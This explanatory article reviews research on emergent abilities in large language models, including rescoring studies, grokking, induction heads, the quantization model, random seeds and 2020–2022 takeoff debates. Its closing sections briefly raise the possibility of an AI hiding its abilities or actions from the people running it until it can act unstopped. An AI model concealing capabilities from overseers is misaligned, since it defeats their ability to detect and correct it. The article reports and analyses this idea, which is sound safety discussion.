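"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives mixed evidence on how existing harms change with scale. Larger models were more likely to memorise their training text, which can expose private information, though removing duplicate passages from the text reduced this. Larger models did better on a test of gender bias in occupations, but on another test bias could increase with scale when the question was ambiguous. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a test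 whose questions were selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. On a multiple-choice version, the largest Gopher model did much better than chance, a sudden improvement over smaller Gopher models. Wei and colleagues say that such risks matter whether or not they meet the definition of emergence.

The LessWrong contributor aog, who had argued against the idea that AI would suddenly cross a threshold of general intelligence, called the survey strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. That is a reasonable reading of the test scores. But an abrupt gain on one task is much smaller than an abrupt gain in general intelligence, and aog did not think the survey settled whether AI would cross such a threshold suddenly.

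### What researchers now mean by emergence

The 2022 definition of "emergent" is still the most common, but people now also use the word in ways that don't require a jump in ability. Berti and colleagues note that some apply it to anything a model learns without specific training, or to a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

In 2025, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell proposed a stricter definition from the study of complex systems. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can find a simpler mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour without reference to its individual parameters. Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every molecule. A sudden rise in scores would not be enough, and an ability that improved gradually could qualify.

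Berti and colleagues take this approach in their survey, asking whether researchers can identify a mechanism that tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether it explains the behaviour well enough that the finer details no longer matter. Researchers have begun to gather such evidence for only a handful of abilities. Meeting the stricter standard would make an ability predictable only if researchers could find the mechanism, or some precursor of it, in a model that does not yet have the ability.

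## Rescoring the same tasks: how far the jumps come from the measure

A test score can jump because the model changed abruptly, or because the scoring rule gives no credit for gradual improvement until it is nearly complete. The 2022 surveys relied mostly on published scores, so they could not fully separate these explanations. Other researchers then rescored some of the same tasks using different measures.

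### What the loss on the answers showed in 2022

The BIG-bench researchers had already noticed that accuracy on a task could rise sharply while the loss on the correct answers changed smoothly. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues examined this loss on six BIG-bench tasks they had classed as emergent for Google's LaMDA models. Three tasks required a written answer, such as an unscrambled word, and three were multiple-choice. If the loss fell as models grew, even while scores stayed near chance, the smaller models were improving in a way the scores didn't measure, whereas a flat loss would mean they weren't getting better at the task.

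The loss fell on all six tasks. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters got nearly all the written answers wrong, but the larger ones among them gave the correct answers more probability. The loss curves for the written tasks also had an "elbow", or bend, at the size where scores began to rise, so something changed there even on this finer measure.

Wei and colleagues argued that a lack of credit for partly correct answers could not be the whole cause of the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise.

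The multiple-choice results also show that the loss can fall without a model getting better at the task. As the models grew, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of two-option questions but always gives one option a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. It is right half the time, and its average loss on the correct option is about 2.3. A model that knows just as little but gives both options 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, which is 70% lower, although its accuracy is still 50%.

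Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the probabilities of the right and wrong options began to separate. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports the same pattern on six BIG-bench tasks with breakthroughs. Scores climbed steeply once a model's perplexity on held-out text dropped below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). In models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

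### How a smooth error can produce a sharp score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned the suspicion about scoring into a testable model. They defined emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's output on a specific task as scale increases, and argued that the researcher's choice of measure could create both the sharpness and the unpredictability.

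Their model starts with a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as a power law:

loss = (c / N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting one token right is *e* to the power of minus the loss. Call this probability p. If an answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, then

exact-match score = p^k

average number of wrong tokens = k × (1 − p)

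The second measure is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of five tokens, the two measures behave quite differently:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
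| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, or from 0.7 to 0.9, removes an average of one wrong token from a five-token answer. The exact-match score rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and 42 in the second.

A short test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At a token accuracy of 0.3, the true exact-match score is about 0.24%, and a test with 100 questions has a 78% chance of showing zero, so it will probably miss the model's early improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues add that having few large models to test can make the later rise look more sudden.

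They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, and they use the power law only as an illustration. Even so, the formula gives a rough idea of how much the scoring rule leaves unexplained. Under the formula, −ln(exact-match score) equals the loss per token times the number of tokens in the answer. When GPT-3's score on two-digit addition jumped from 11.9% to 55.5% with a doubling in size, −ln(score) fell from 2.13 to 0.59. The loss on the answers must therefore have fallen by about 72%, however many tokens each answer had. For the same doubling, the 2020 scaling law predicts that the average loss on ordinary text falls by only about 5%.

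Exact-match scoring alone cannot turn a 5% fall in loss into a jump of that size, so the loss on sums must have been falling much faster than the average loss. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which requires only that the error on the task itself changes smoothly. But a forecaster with only the overall loss curve would not have predicted the improvement under any scoring rule.

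### The same answers under other measures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Performance on the longer answers jumped under exact-match scoring but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

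They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under exact-match scoring. Each extra token in the answer lowered the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor, close to what the formula predicts. This is good evidence that some of the zeros in earlier results did not mean a complete lack of ability.

The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker. There were only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the shape of the curve between those two is unknown. Partial credit can also reward something other than the ability being tested. A model that can't add, but has learned how many digits a sum should have and can guess the first one, will need fewer corrections than a model that answers at random.

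For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published results. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39 preferred measures for BIG-bench tasks. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases used one of two measures, exact match or right-or-wrong grading of multiple-choice questions. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each measure, because if most tasks used these two, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

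Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some combinations of task, measure and model family in BIG-bench would probably look emergent by chance, because there are so many of them. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations (they put the number at about a million).

Wei and colleagues had tried partial credit in 2022, rescoring three written tasks with every measure that BIG-bench provided, and the jumps remained. But some of these measures can also change sharply. BLEU, for instance, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference answer and multiplies the four results together when averaging them, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A correct three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and a similar measure,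 ROUGE-L-Sum, can fall sharply when the error per token rises slightly.

For LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks, they replaced the all-or-nothing grade with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better. However, like the loss, it can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident, even if the model still can't identify the correct answer. In the two-option example above, this change reduces the squared error on the correct option from 0.49 to 0.25.

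Schaeffer and colleagues then created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead scored the networks by how many images had an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a measure can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

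The paper limits its message to the claim that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". An article publicizing the work by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, went further. It reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed". According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

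### Thresholds that remain under smooth measures

The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared task scores with loss instead of model size. They trained three of the models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens each and tested them about every 43 billion tokens, which gave far more points on the curve than the surveys of 2022 had.

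Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K math problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The first stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it only approached 0.75, the score a model gets on four-option questions by giving every option a probability of 0.25. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear, since the score can improve while the model does no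 better than guessing.

Difficulty with the lettered format may have held back the smaller Gopher models on MMLU, but it probably does not explain this threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores began to improve later because the test is harder.

Combined with a scaling law that has a floor, a loss threshold implies a threshold in model size:

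N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Here η is the loss at which the ability appears, L∞ is the unavoidable loss, and N₀ and α are the constants of the scaling law for a fixed amount of training text. A smaller model can reach the same loss with more training text, which helps explain why the model size needed for an ability keeps changing. Du and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

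These results support a threshold better than a leap, because scores rose gradually once they were above chance. A laboratory that knows the threshold can predict when its next model will cross it, but Du and colleagues found the threshold only by training models past it. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, all of which stayed close to chance on the four late benchmarks. The loss threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other laboratories' models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. Its closeness to the 2.1 in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* may be a coincidence.

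Continuous measures can also track compute poorly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper with Schaeffer again as lead author, traces how a multiple-choice score loses its connection to compute. The researchers measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute in five model families. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge benchmark, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the available options reduced the share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced it further.

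Most of the loss in predictability therefore occurred when the wrong options entered the calculation, before any all-or-nothing scoring. The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options, and changes in their probabilities do not reliably cancel out over many questions. So smooth measures can remove an artificial jump without making a benchmark easy to forecast.

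*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) responded to the criticism by looking for jumps without using pass-or-fail scores. Several continuous measures, including word length and changes in vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time, which the paper interprets as a real reorganisation of the models. This agreement between measures makes a scoring artefact less likely. But the models were small, and a change in the words a model uses is quite different from a new ability to add or write programs.

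*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends checking a claimed jump under different measures and prompts, on separate subsets of the questions, and against what is known about the mechanism. Subsets matter because an average over easy and hard questions can show a threshold that neither group shows alone. Few of the jumps reported in 2022 have gone through all these checks.

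### When every step has to succeed

Rescoring an answer doesn't make it more useful. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers gains little from an answer with four of its five digits right, so exact match is the appropriate measure for that person. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and say they knew of no studies of whether people's judgements also have thresholds.

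The same applies to some dangers. Toxic text does more harm the more of it there is, so a gradual measure suits it. But an attack on a computer network may require a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. If such a task has 32 steps and the chance of success at each is independent of the others, the chance of completing all of them is the reliability per step to the power of 32. (A later section describes a real test with 32 steps.)

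| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

A safety team that tracked single steps would see reliability rise from 90% to 98%, while the complete attack went from almost always failing to working about half the time. This jump comes from the scoring rule, just as Schaeffer and colleagues describe, but it would be a mistake to call it a mirage, because a real attack does fail if any step fails.

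Real attacks can succeed more or less often than this arithmetic implies. If a system detects each failure and can retry the step once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4% to 72% with no change to the model. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack, and 20 independent attempts without those retries give about a 50% chance of at least one success. But a defender who detects the first failure may prevent any second attempt.

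Partial success can also be dangerous if a person supplies the rest. A model that can complete 25 of the 32 steps may be of little use alone but very useful to someone who can do the other seven. In that case, the number of completed steps is a better measure of the threat than the rate of complete success. The choice of measure depends on who would use the system and how, which can't be determined from the model's outputs alone.

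### What a forecaster would need to know

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth measures for forecasting, or a very large number of test questions if the measure has to be all-or-nothing. To use a smooth measure as a warning of danger, a forecaster needs a proxy task on which performance improves steadily before the dangerous ability appears, and needs to know what score on it indicates real danger.

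In the 32-step example, the proxy is reliability per step, and a 50% chance of complete success requires about 97.9%. Near that level, a small error in the forecast of reliability greatly changes the predicted chance of success. A forecast of 97% per step implies a 38% chance of completing the attack, but the chance is 27% if the true figure is 96%, and 52% if it is 98%. The forecaster also has to know the number of steps. At 98% per step, doubling the task to 64 steps lowers the chance of success from 52% to 27%.

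Finding a proxy is harder for a harmful ability that nobody has yet observed. Researchers could rescore GPT-3's addition because they knew the correct answers and had seen the largest model succeed. Before a harmful ability appears, a laboratory has to guess which tasks that ability depends on, and its tests may not include all of them.

Even a complete list of steps can mislead a forecaster who averages over them. Suppose a model completes 31 of the 32 steps with 99.9% reliability but always fails the last. Its average reliability is about 97%, which suggests that it completes the whole task about a third of the time, when it never does. If its successor completes the last step as reliably as the others, the success rate goes from zero to about 97%. Whether anyone could predict that change depends on whether models learn single steps gradually.

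## Inside the models: how abrupt learning can add up to a smooth curve

The scores of finished models show little about whether each component of an ability arrived gradually or all at once. To find out, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and compare their behaviour and internal workings. Two studies published in 2022 found abrupt changes within single training runs.

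### Grokking

The first study, *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), trained a transformer with only about 400,000 parameters on small tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. In this system, 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. There are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained the model on half of them and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so the model could learn about the numbers only from the problems.

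Within 1,000 training steps (updates to the parameters), the model got nearly all the training sums right. It got very few of the unseen sums right until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking". The loss on the unseen sums got worse until about step 100,000, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the delay.

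Grokking depends heavily on the training conditions. It was typical when the model had barely enough examples to learn the rule. With more examples, performance on seen and unseen sums improved more or less together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Grokking also happens long after a model has memorised its training examples, whereas large language models may see most of their text only once. Grokking therefore shows that a long delay is possible, but is weak evidence that dangerous abilities in large models will appear this way.

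### Induction heads

The second study found an abrupt change in models trained on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Transformers contain attention heads, which weight the earlier tokens and pass on information from those with high weights. Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

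The opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "The Dursleys" several times, and the models read the name in pieces, the last of which is "leys". After the first mention, two heads in different layers can work together to complete the name:

1. The first head adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "leys" now carries a record that it followed "Durs".
2. When "Durs" appears again, the second head, the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "leys".

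The same procedure works for any repeated sequence, including one that never appeared in training.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, by how much the loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models came only 1% to 2% of the way through training.

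The change was widespread enough to leave a small bump in the otherwise smooth loss curve. The models got worse at some predictions, such as "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

Experiments on small models support the view that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning, but they improved at it when the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form the heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational. Each model had only about 15 checkpoints, so another mechanism could have formed in the same window.

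### Jumps over time and jumps between sizes

A jump during training is different from a jump between model sizes. After the change, in-context learning by this measure was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13 billion-parameter model. Someone comparing only the finished models would have seen no jump between those sizes, although every model had gone through one during training.

A skill that appears suddenly during training can, however, look like one that appears suddenly as models get larger. Suppose a small model would learn a skill at step 200,000 and a large one at step 100,000, but the developer stops training both at step 143,000. Only the large model would have the skill, even though the small one would have learned it with more training.

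Conversely, an ability might improve gradually during every training run but improve substantially only in large models. The findings of 2022 therefore do not show that abilities improve abruptly as models get larger. Connecting abrupt learning to scaling laws requires a further argument.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one such argument. They call the basic units of a model's knowledge and skill "quanta", and make three assumptions:

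1. A model either has a skill or lacks it, with nothing in between.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model learns more of the same list.
3. The frequencies with which text requires the skills follow a power law. The skill in place k on the list is needed with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

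In the simplest version, predicting each token requires one skill. The loss on that token is b if the model lacks the skill and a if it has it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of approximately

L = a + c × n^(−α)

where c is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size. The avoidable loss therefore falls as a power law in parameters, as in the scaling laws of 2020.

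A small example shows how the steps disappear in the average. Suppose α is 1 and learning a skill reduces the loss from 1 to 0 on the tokens that need it. The most common skill is needed for 61% of tokens, the second most common for 15%, and the tenth for 0.6%.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens that need the tenth skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 1 |
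| 8 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0 |

Each doubling of the number of skills learned comes closer than the last to halving the average loss, so the points soon lie almost on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The loss on tokens that need the tenth skill drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, but this lowers the average by only 0.006.

The curve is much flatter in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia, a public family of models. With that exponent, halving the avoidable loss would take about 4,000 times as many skills.

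The model also explains why some benchmark scores jump while others rise steadily. A score jumps when the task depends on one skill, or on several close together on the list, and rises gradually when the task depends on skills spread along the list.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that someone could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With an exponent of 0.083, a model ten times larger would learn skills down to about a twelfth of the frequency of the smaller model's rarest skills. To use this method, a laboratory would have to estimate the frequency of a skill its models do not yet have.

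### How well the quantization model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested their idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the problem.

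The evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the second pattern as many small skills helping with the same prediction, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so they note that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

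Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly, by grouping tokens whose prediction errors would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but also with values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. They had the resources to run this analysis only on the smallest Pythia model.

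Later theoretical work supports parts of the quantization model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical description of the data, but its own model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

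Nobody can therefore tell from a smooth loss curve alone whether a model learned its individual skills abruptly or gradually.

### Tasks that need a minimum depth

Some abilities may be impossible for models below a certain size. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied problems in which a model has to follow a chain of references, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" He proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a chain of D steps requires at least log₃(2D) layers, because each layer can at most triple the number of linked tokens whose information has reached the end of the text. A chain of 5 steps therefore needs at least 3 layers, and a chain of 14 needs at least 4.

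Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergent abilities are a mirage created by the scoring rule. It shows how an ability could really require a minimum model size. But under the same formula, 4 layers might be enough for 40 steps, and even the smallest of Anthropic's full-scale models, with 13 million parameters, had 4 layers. The limit is therefore far too low to explain the jumps that the 2022 surveys found in models with billions of parameters. It also applies only when a model answers in one go, because a model that writes out each intermediate result has to follow only one link at a time.

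Having enough layers did not guarantee success either. When Muşat rewarded small transformers only for the last item in the chain, they failed at 3 steps no matter how many layers they had. When he also rewarded the intermediate items, they learned the chain one step at a time. Training data can therefore matter as much as size.

### Same size, different outcomes

Whether a model with enough layers and suitable data learns an ability can still depend on chance. Training starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so researchers can repeat a run with only the seed changed.

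Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, carried out the experiments on counting and addition in which runs of the same size split into successes and failures. A revised version from 2026 adds several tests of the explanation. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the split, the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the runs still formed two groups.

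In the addition task, the models had to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. No one-layer model could do it, however wide it was. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs failed until the models were larger still. A curve based on one run per model size would therefore typically jump at a larger size than the task required, which could lead a researcher to overestimate the minimum.

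Zhao and colleagues did not have the compute to train large models hundreds of times, so they took two public models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers to random parameters, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU questions, the smaller models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer with a valid option, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger models consistently scored around 25% or above.

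This split mainly concerns the format of the answers, and retraining the last layers is a limited substitute for retraining a whole model. But the result matters for forecasts made from loss, because the runs' losses on the MMLU answers fell into clusters while their general training losses formed a single smooth group. Runs with similar general training loss, the measure that laboratories forecast, can therefore differ in whether they can take the test at all.

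### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind such differences. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and 154 checkpoints per run. In one task, the prompt contained a string and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply.

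Some of the smaller models never learned this task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied between seeds. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on the relevant tokens.

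To test whether the attention patterns caused the improvement, the researchers used the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the earlier model, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the later model's. They then chose the 16 heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer, and replaced those patterns together. This recovered most of the later model's performance, although the rest of the earlier model was unchanged. The results were similar for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

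Experiments on artificial tasks suggested why such patterns are hard to learn. In one task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As the rows got longer, the models took longer to make any progress, although the rule was no more complicated. With rows of 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the models' attention towards the relevant cells, progress began after about 100 steps.

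The evidence has limits. The Pythia models tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a change that looks sudden could have been gradual within that interval. The main tests used one prompt per task. Other prompts for the same task began to work at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more smoothly.

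Ten seeds are also too few to estimate a probability precisely. If the true success rate at some size were 74%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all ten runs succeeded.

If chance plays a similar role in large models, one model's lack of an ability is poor evidence that another of the same size will lack it. Suppose each model of a given size has a 30% chance of having the ability. If five developers each trained one independently, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the models had it. That combined chance may matter more to governments than the forecast for any one laboratory.

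### Signs before the behaviour changes

Abrupt behaviour can have gradual causes inside the model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performed modular addition after grokking. They found that this mechanism had grown gradually while the model still failed on unseen sums. Someone measuring the mechanism would have seen the improvement coming before accuracy on those sums rose.

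Induction heads also depend on several parts. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held selected internal signals fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. A developer could in principle monitor such parts separately. The attention experiment on Pythia also suggests that several parts are involved, because the earlier checkpoint could not have succeeded with borrowed attention patterns unless it already had much of the other machinery it needed.

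The timing of an abrupt change can follow a rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length would make the time about four times as long. They established this for a minimal task and a modified transformer, so the rule may not hold for ordinary language models.

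These methods give an early warning only if researchers know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues had first analysed a model that could already do the sums, and Baherwani and colleagues took their attention patterns from a checkpoint that already had the ability. A laboratory could look for the same mechanisms in its next model, but if no model has yet shown an ability, researchers have no finished mechanism to study. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.

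## The takeoff argument: what smooth curves were said to prove, 2020 to 2022

People who study AI risk argued, mostly in essays and online discussions, about what researchers' measurements of loss and test scores meant for takeoff. They reported few experiments of their own. Such arguments cannot establish how abruptly abilities arrive, but they can clarify which conclusions follow from a smooth loss curve and which need a further assumption.

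### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

Soon after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, the independent writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the model's results supported the hypothesis that intelligence does not need a complicated design. On this view, simple neural networks become more intelligent as they get larger and train on more varied data with more compute.

Gwern had doubted that the gains would continue this far, because results from other large models had suggested to him that the curves were starting to flatten and that scaling beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was still on trend. He estimated that it had cost about $5 million to train and thought models with trillions of parameters were affordable.

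He also argued that scale brings new kinds of ability. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which he considered different in kind from what GPT-2 could do. He suggested that a network first lowers its loss by memorising text and picking up superficial patterns. It can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need, but it cannot store every sum on the internet. After enough examples, the general method takes less space than the memorised answers, and the network may switch to it abruptly. This was a conjecture about GPT-3. The grokking experiments later found a similar delay between memorising and generalising, but in tiny networks under special conditions.

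The loss trend gave Gwern a reason to expect larger models to keep improving, but he noted that nothing in GPT-3's scores on standard language tests would have led anyone to expect the quality of its writing. He asked, "How do we predict what emerges when?" but offered no method. Although he was very enthusiastic about the scaling laws, he did not claim that particular abilities would arrive predictably.

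Two years later, Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, wrote that the curves had still not bent, and predicted that both capabilities and their release to the public would remain patchy and abrupt. In notes he later added on how his other forecasts turned out, he considers his most important mistake the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to powerful models. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT later that year led its competitors to give people that access. According to Gwern, nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realised how popular a somewhat better model with a more convenient web page would become. A forecast of the model's abilities would have missed the sudden effect that this modest technical improvement had on the world.

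### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano made his argument for slow takeoff in 2018, before the scaling laws, and based it on economics. He argued that a slightly worse system would come before an incredibly intelligent AI and would change the world almost as much.

His test was whether a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time as about 25 years. The corresponding growth rates show how extreme even the slow version is:

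| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A common objection to Christiano's view is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful. If a small change could make a product ten times better, some company would probably have made it already.

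This reply works best for abilities that customers pay for. A company has a strong commercial reason to notice early that its model is getting better at programming, but less reason to check whether it could hide its actions from the people running it. An ability that nobody is trying to improve or measure could grow unnoticed, much like the unused potential Christiano describes in chimpanzees.

### Yudkowsky's objections

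Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the 2018 essay in an online chat in September 2021, and the transcript appeared later that year. Yudkowsky accepted that people can always look back and find weaker predecessors of a powerful system, but he denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions.

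He also compared AI that can improve itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. At a factor of 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A tiny, smooth change in the factor therefore produces an enormous change in the number of neutrons. The comparison shows that this can happen, but not that AI development has such a threshold. Nobody knows a value for AI that corresponds to the critical factor of 1 in a chain reaction.

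Yudkowsky had other reasons to doubt that economic output would give a warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology worked, and a capable AI might hide its abilities until it could use them without being stopped. In either case, output might never double over four years even if abilities had grown gradually. Because Christiano's test measures economic impact, a failed test would not show that the abilities had arrived suddenly.

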